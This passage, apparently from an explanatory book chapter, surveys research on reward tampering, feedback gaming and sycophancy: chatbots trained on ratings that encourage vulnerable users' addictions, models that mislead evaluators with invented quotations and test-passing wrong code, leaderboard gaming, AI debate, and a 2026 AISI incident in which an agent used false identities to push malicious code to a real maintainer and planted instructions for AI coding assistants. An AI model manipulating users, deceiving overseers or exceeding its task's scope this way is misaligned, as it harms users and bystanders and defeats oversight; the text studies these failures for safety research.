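| Changes v_diamond, avoids the user and collects both | 2 | 0 |

The agent's best plan produces a result that is worth nothing to the user.

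Everitt and colleagues point out that whether this is tampering depends on how the designer interprets the grid. If the two value tiles were ordinary parts of the game, stepping on one would be good play. It becomes tampering because the designer regards those tiles as the reward function and assumes the agent will leave them alone and won't avoid the user. The argument over whether Palisade's chess models cheated by editing the game file was about a similar unstated assumption.

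### The game as a diagram

The causal influence diagrams that showed why a recommender might influence its users' opinions also distinguish the two ways of earning reward here. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows are solid.

In the diagram of the grid game, a solid arrow runs from the agent's first action to the next state, which includes the positions of the rocks and diamonds, and another runs from that state to the reward. The designer wants the agent to use this path. The tampering path runs from the same action to the stored values, and from those values to the reward.

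Another circle represents what the user really wants. An arrow runs from it to the stored values because the user can correct them, but no arrow runs from it directly to the reward. The user's wishes therefore affect the agent's reward only through the stored values, which the agent can change.

As with the recommender, the agent may have such a path but no reason to use it. For example, if the program already gave the highest possible reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues also propose ways to build agents that have no such path.

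### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the inputs

An agent can interfere with its reward in several places:

| What the agent interferes with | In the grid game | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | It changes a stored value | A game-playing agent uses a bug in Super Mario to run its own code and set the score |
| The human feedback that shapes the function | It avoids the user's correction | An agent forges an update from its manufacturer |
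| The information the function receives | It sticks pictures of diamonds on its camera | A self-driving car uses a GPS fault to appear to have arrived |

The examples in the last column are hypothetical, although the Super Mario bug is real. Everitt and colleagues count feedback tampering as a kind of reward function tampering, because the feedback determines what the function becomes. Input tampering gives the function false information without changing it.

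The camera example comes from a second version of the grid game, in which the reward program's only view is through the agent's own camera, which shows four tiles at a time. The agent can cover the camera's view with pictures of diamonds, walk to the goal area, and be rewarded for diamonds that aren't there. But this also blinds the agent, which gives it some reason not to do it. It doesn't have that reason if the agent and the reward program get different information, as a chatbot and its user often do. For example, the chatbot may see an error message from a booking website while the user sees only the chatbot's reply.

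Gaming a reward means exploiting a mistake in how the designer specified it. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Alignment of Language Agents* that tampering can happen even without such a mistake, because control over the feedback helps an agent score well whatever the feedback was meant to measure. They also challenge the idea that agents limited to writing text can do little harm. When a person supplies the reward, the agent can influence it through text alone.

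### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns when user ratings are its reward. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and had language models play the users. The chatbot practised four kinds of conversation:

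| Conversation | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, making the user much more likely to try it |
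| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. After each of the chatbot's replies, the simulated user rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers used the model's probability for every possible rating, rather than a single answer, to calculate

reward = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

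Training then repeated the same cycle:

1. The chatbot holds a large batch of conversations, each one or two turns long.
2. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discard the rest.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.
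4. The updated chatbot holds the next batch.

Nobody told the chatbot to influence users, and before training it rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The chatbot's replies varied at random, and the slightly more encouraging ones scored better, so training made them more common, much as selection for wins produced the distant opening move in the 1997 tic-tac-toe tournament. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model.

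In the booking conversations, the tool failed every time and users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot could not succeed honestly, so it gave up little reward by lying. The therapy conversations are more worrying because the chatbot could give good advice and had done so before training. It stopped because these users rated good advice poorly.

### Finding the few users who reward harm

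Most real people in therapy would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of simulated user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. In one example, from a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take some to get through the working week. The chatbot urged him to take the drug when the notes described him as overly dependent on its guidance, but it responded to the same message with support and advice against taking it when they described him as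 willing to examine how his addiction had affected his family.

A simple calculation shows why the small share gave so little protection. Let q be the chance that a particular user is gameable, a the rating the chatbot gains by encouraging harm if they are, and b the rating it loses if they aren't. Encouraging harm pays when

q × a > (1 − q) × b, which means q > b / (a + b)

If a and b are equal, q must be above 50%. When 2% of users are gameable, a clue raises q above 50% only if it is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The notes in the experiment provided an almost perfect clue. Being rare therefore protects vulnerable people only if the chatbot can't easily recognise them.

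The chatbot could also learn to target gameable users from a clue unrelated to vulnerability. In another test, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because the mention had made it more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages and the chatbot had to tell the users apart through conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

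Paid raters are usually harder to target in this way because the model has no information about the individual who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. Users, however, often tell a chatbot a great deal about themselves before they rate it.

### Fixes that failed or moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

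The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm and a version that trained the chatbot against the rejected conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking. Users discover a false confirmation when they arrive without a ticket, but they may never find out why the chatbot talked them out of a trip.

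In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became plainly harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. A filter can therefore judge individual conversations fairly well without preventing the chatbot from learning harmful behavior from all of them together.

Standard tests also failed to detect the change. Even when every user in training was gameable, scores often barely changed on two tests of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and one of toxic language. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The safety examples improved some scores without fixing the behaviour in therapy conversations, so a developer who relied on the tests could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

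The researchers also asked the chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so they are weak evidence that this was why it gave the advice. But they do suggest that developers can't expect a chatbot's written reasoning to show that it is pursuing high ratings.

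### Why this is gaming and not tampering

Everitt and colleagues had earlier used the term "feedback tampering" for manipulating users into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward without benefiting the users. That description fits these experiments well, but Williams and colleagues chose "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" suggested a deeper and more lasting change in a person, such as a change in their values.

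The simulated users didn't change in that way. The models that played them stayed the same throughout training, so the process that produced the ratings did too. The gameable users would have rewarded encouragement from the start, and the chatbot learned this during training.

The advice conversations are closer to tampering. The chatbot persuaded users to do something harmful, and they enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the same conversation. The chatbot changed the reward by changing the person's situation. Williams and colleagues accept that their results could also fit the mathematical description of tampering.

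The choice of word affects which remedies look promising. Better feedback could solve the problem if users reward the wrong things. But if a chatbot can change what users want, even feedback that perfectly reflects their wishes at the time would reward the chatbot for changing those wishes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

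OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the causes. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

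Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

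The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new training signal. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to:

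- test for sycophancy before each release;
- let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the numbers look good;
- give more weight to testers' impressions and add an optional early trial for users;
- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback.

The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up training than people often assume. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, had changed several things at once, and never published a test that removed only the new signal. The episode is better evidence about how faults are detected. OpenAI's tests missed this one, but it became obvious within days of release, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

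### What simulated users can and can't show

Simulated users let researchers run experiments that would be unethical or impractical with real people, such as training a chatbot to encourage addictions or presenting the same person to it twice with only one trait changed. The Williams experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot given ordinary training will learn to find and exploit users who reward harm, if such users exist and the chatbot can recognise them.

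These experiments can't show how many real people would respond this way. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, as are harmful actions that reliably lead to good experiences. In most settings, the simulated users were also copies of the chatbot's starting model, so the chatbot may have learned to please a language model playing a person. Real users can also find out that a booking doesn't exist, long after the simulated conversation would have ended.

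Real feedback is also much rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a reaction of this kind. Meta's researchers trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

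| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had received twice as many hearts as average.

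This is much milder than what Williams and colleagues found, but the study reported averages for all users and for broad types of conversation, which could hide harm to a small group. The rarity of feedback doesn't rule out targeting at this scale either, because the training data contained 100,000 Love reactions. If 2% of users were gameable and reacted as often as everyone else, about 2,000 of those reactions would have come from them.

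A chatbot can also exploit the model that predicts people's reactions without pleasing the people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's character chatbots. On conversations from real users, the prediction model rated the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure. But in the live test, engagement among people who used the chatbots fell by 2.9%. Meta's team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

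*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed feedback on Anthropic's Claude, provides the best evidence that people reward some harmful conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users in ways they might regret received more thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. These conversations were a small share of the total, and some users may have wanted to leave decisions to the model. Even so, a company that trained on these ratings alone would reward the model for such conversations.

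### Agreement in newer models

The most detailed recent measurements suggest that human feedback only partly explains sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot replies, and calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

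The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For false claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote for the reply they like, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The difference therefore seems to depend heavily on how researchers collect the feedback and from whom.

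Information about the user can also make a model more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user immediately before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial, and the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, were not tested. But the result suggests that the additional personalisation in OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode could increase inappropriate agreement.

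Replacing the human scorer with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score a small model's replies for qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They chose 20 qualities because each seemed likely to favour agreement, and had another model write the scoring instructions without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the instructions were to reward replies that avoided correcting users' factual errors. After training, the models whose judges favoured these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models whose judges favoured the opposite. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities and grew during training.

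## Human judges who accept wrong answers

A user's rating measures only the user's reaction, but many tasks have a correct result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a robot told to pick up a ball has either done so or not. If the person scoring the task can check only part of the result, an agent can do well on that part and still fail at the task.

### The robot hand of 2017

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, that replaces a hand-written reward with a person's choices. The person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the one that looks closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent to earn that reward, and then shows the person more clips, favouring the pairs where its predictions are least certain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about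 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reports that people had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did.

Another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A flat image contains little information about depth, so evaluators could easily mistake this for a real grasp. As in the 1997 tic-tac-toe tournament, selecting for success was enough to produce the trick.

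OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. But the researchers could do this only because they had noticed the fault and knew what information the evaluators were missing. The blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* treats the robot hand as an early case of the broader problem of people giving feedback on behaviour they can only partly observe.

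### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

Evaluators can also miss errors because they have too little time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), so someone reading at 400 words a minute would finish about a third of one in that time. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers checked whether programs were correct with an average of 34 tests per problem.

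The researchers trained the models on rewards that imitated human judgement and were not designed to encourage deception. For reading, they tried one reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar answers and another fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

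The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had given an answer before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
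| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In programming, the approval rate and the evaluators' error rate rose by almost the same amount, as we would expect if nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first reading case, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

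Carelessness doesn't explain why evaluators accepted wrong answers. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that training on an imitation of human judgement caused the problem.

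Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its faulty logic was subtler and its invented evidence was more believable. It supported one wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

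The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model also made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its code was harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the original model's program.

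The incentive resembles that of the chess agent with little chance of winning honestly. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

approval = p × t + (1 − p) × f

A model that can't easily raise p can still raise f, and this pays more when p is low.

Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. A stronger model would get more of these questions right, which reduces the incentive, but its remaining errors could be more convincing. The study didn't vary the evaluators' skill, and experts with unlimited time would presumably have caught more errors. Detecting such errors automatically may also be difficult. A method that uses a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from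 a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance here.

### Ranking models by popular vote

Votes on Chatbot Arena also decide a public leaderboard on which AI companies compete. Each vote compares answers from two unnamed models, and the site estimates a strength β for each model from

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

and rescales the strengths into scores. Many prompts have no correct answer, but visitors also vote on factual questions and needn't check the facts. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in how companies evaluate models, re-judged 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That is about what we would expect if the voters had tossed coins, which seems too harsh, since the leaderboard does tend to place stronger models above weaker ones.

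In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena's leaderboard, where it came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta labelled it "experimental", but many users assumed it was the version they could download. The downloadable version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A user's post reproduced in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the downloadable version in 32nd place.

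In this case Meta, rather than its model, gamed the specification. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customised models. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top.

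### Publishing only the best score

Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the more general practice of letting companies test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before Llama 4 came out. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

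Picking the highest score from several versions of a model raises the result even when all the versions are equally good. If random error in the scores has a standard deviation of s, the highest of 10 scores will on average be about 1.5s above the mean, and the highest of 27 about 2s above it. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

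LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within the margin of error. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from random error. The more important disagreement was over the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

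LMArena's estimate looks reasonable for identical models. A leaderboard that Willison reproduced in April 2025 gives a model with 3,325 votes a margin of error of about 12 points. That implies an s of about 6, so the best of 50 such scores would be about 13 points too high. This error also shrinks as new votes arrive after release. LMArena promised that if more than 10 models were tested privately at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test multiple versions.

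However, new votes remove only the effect of luck. If one of 27 versions is better at pleasing voters, it will keep that advantage no matter how many people vote. LMArena thinks it is good to help companies identify their best model, which is fair if voters reward the right qualities. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response ignored the incentive to game the system.

### Correcting for style

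The group behind Chatbot Arena had already tried to separate what an answer says from how it looks. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here z measures how much longer or more formatted A's answer is, and γ is the weight voters seem to give that difference. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

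Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the ranking formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental Llama 4 model dropped in the ranking once the formula accounted for this.

These corrections can also remove credit that a model deserves. An answer that shows its reasoning may be both longer and more accurate, as LMSYS acknowledges, and the votes alone don't show whether people preferred it for its length or its accuracy. The method also corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, such as length, and would miss others, such as invented statistics.

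### A second player who gains by finding the error

Judges might do better if someone pointed out errors to them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Each system earns its reward by winning, so it benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. The judge doesn't have to check everything. In the reading task, for example, an opponent could point out that a quotation doesn't appear in the passage, and the judge could confirm this in far less time than it takes to read the whole text. The proposal assumes that false claims are harder to defend than to refute.

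An opponent also has a reason to attack correct answers. Suppose its criticism changes the judge's mind about an accepted answer with probability r if the answer is wrong and s if it is right. Leaving aside answers that the judge had already rejected, debate corrects more mistakes than it causes when

(1 − p) × f × r > p × t × s

Suppose 80% of answers are right, and a judge working alone accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Help then improves the judge's accuracy only if the share of wrongly accepted answers it leads the judge to reject (r) is more than six times the share of correctly accepted answers it leads the judge to reject (s). This makes it hard to improve on a judge who trusts a mostly reliable system. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI output, also found it difficult to give useful help to judges who know that the system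 is usually right.

### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments, short debates didn't make judges more accurate. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose by 6.9 percentage points after they read a debate. It fell by 1.3 points after consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

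In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

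The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, and judges who guessed after the debate would have reached 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about 10 points. But a separate group of about 127 people, who read debates before discussing them, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. Although that rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, the final figure is well above what guessing would produce, so the debates probably help.

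Discussing the debate with other judges did not help. Carro and colleagues got the best result, 65.3%, by combining the judges' separate votes and giving more weight to confident votes.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could mislead judges even when an opponent could reply. Two language models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The 369 judges hadn't read the story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, faulty logic or a framing meant to anchor the judge's later impressions. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic.

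The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so rhetoric not selected this way might have less effect. The opponent's speeches were also the same as in the debate without the tactic, so the opponent had no chance to expose it. Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, which suggests that an opponent could help by pointing out the tactic.

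Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. The stories may explain some of this difference. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same within each, so the truthful side may have spoken first in the easier ones.

### Training debaters to win

The debaters in these experiments were not trained on their judges' verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on verdicts from an AI judge. (RLAIF uses feedback from an AI system instead of people.) The model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged its solutions. Without an opponent, the solver learned to make the judge accept wrong answers, much as Wen's models did with people. The researchers then had the same model also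 play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

This worked only with a limit on how much the critic could write. In early runs without one, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped criticisms at 150 words, but they acknowledge that this can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

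A debater can still persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer when the judge can't recognise an error even after someone points it out, when the true explanation needs more time or space than the rules allow, or when the other debater is much less persuasive. Debaters with the same training should learn similar tricks, which may partly cancel out. Any advantage from speaking first would remain unless the organisers showed the arguments in both orders.

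Debate may also fail to help a weak judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but cut the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four fell as the supervised system became stronger.

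The 2026 experiments don't include debaters trained to persuade human judges, which would be the closest test of the original proposal. In Wen's experiments, people were much worse at spotting the models' errors after the models were trained on human-like judgements, so the results with untrained debaters may be too optimistic.

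## A 2026 security exercise that spread to outside software developers

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to win the approval of a software developer who, unlike the judges in those experiments, had not agreed to take part. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing the agent. The developer maintained a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and so helped decide which changes the project would accept.

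### A simulated network with a real internet connection

The test was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data called the flag. According to its *Incident Report*, UK AISI was comparing a new network with one it already used. It tested seven models over 122 runs.

AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most that the models could do. The public can't use the models in this configuration, so the incident is weak evidence of how often the models would behave this way in ordinary use.

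This kind of task is as simple to score as a chess game, because the agent either has the flag or doesn't. The flag also looks the same however the agent got it.

In 10 of the runs, AISI found a total of 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and targeted real people or organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
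| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found the messages and used what the first agent had left. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

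### False identities and a real maintainer

That agent first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, and concluded that the machine would download software from there. If the agent could plant malicious code in the right project, the machine might install it. Security researchers call this a supply-chain attack.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes what followed. The agent got around GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code and emailed the developer to urge approval. After an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent used a second false identity to vouch for it. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code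 again. It also hid instructions where AI coding assistants might read and follow them.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Unlike GPT-4, which deceived a TaskRabbit worker, Mythos 5 found its own target and kept up the deception after people challenged it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had never before seen a model use this kind of social engineering against real people.

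The maintainer's approval would probably not have helped the agent. In AISI's later study of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain that Mythos 5 found the project by searching GitHub for software that matched the theme of the exercise. The network's records showed that some machine had contacted GitHub, but nothing connected that machine to this project. The maintainer was therefore a bystander whom the agent mistook for a way in. An agent can start trying to influence people merely because it believes they can help it, so designers can't assume that outsiders are safe just because they have no influence on the result.

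### How people stopped it

The outside developer had opened the agent's code in an isolated environment, where the code could do no damage, and the maintainer refused the change. The agent still kept pressing the maintainers until it used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process.

AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because the evaluation itself had no live monitoring.

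AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. It acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert, not because a technical barrier prevented it. A more convincing false identity or a less careful maintainer could have changed the outcome.

### Four explanations

UK AISI's first explanation is persistence. The agent had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it. This is accurate but describes the behaviour more than it explains it. Most runs of the same challenge, including most of those with Mythos 5, stayed within scope.

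In some of the instructions, AISI had also mistakenly forbidden access to a part of the network that the intended solution required, so an agent that obeyed them could not get the flag. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this fault. The agent that targeted the maintainer also had faulty instructions, and Anthropic judged that they made success by permitted means "very difficult, if not impossible". This fits the prediction that tasks become open most readily when an agent has no honest way to succeed.

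However, some agents targeted outsiders even though their instructions were workable, so the fault can't be the whole explanation. It may still have made such behaviour more likely, but AISI's public summary doesn't show how often agents targeted outsiders under each kind of instruction, so the size of any effect can't be estimated from it. An agent with workable instructions may still be incapable of solving the task, so these agents may also have had little chance of succeeding honestly.

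The agents could reach the maintainer because they had internet access, but that doesn't explain why they tried to. Without access, they could have made the same plans but could not have carried them out. AISI had judged the risk of giving models this access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Finally, AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to leave the rest of the internet alone. It had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed those instructions. This explanation is easy to test by replaying the incident with a ban in place, and AISI later did something close to that.

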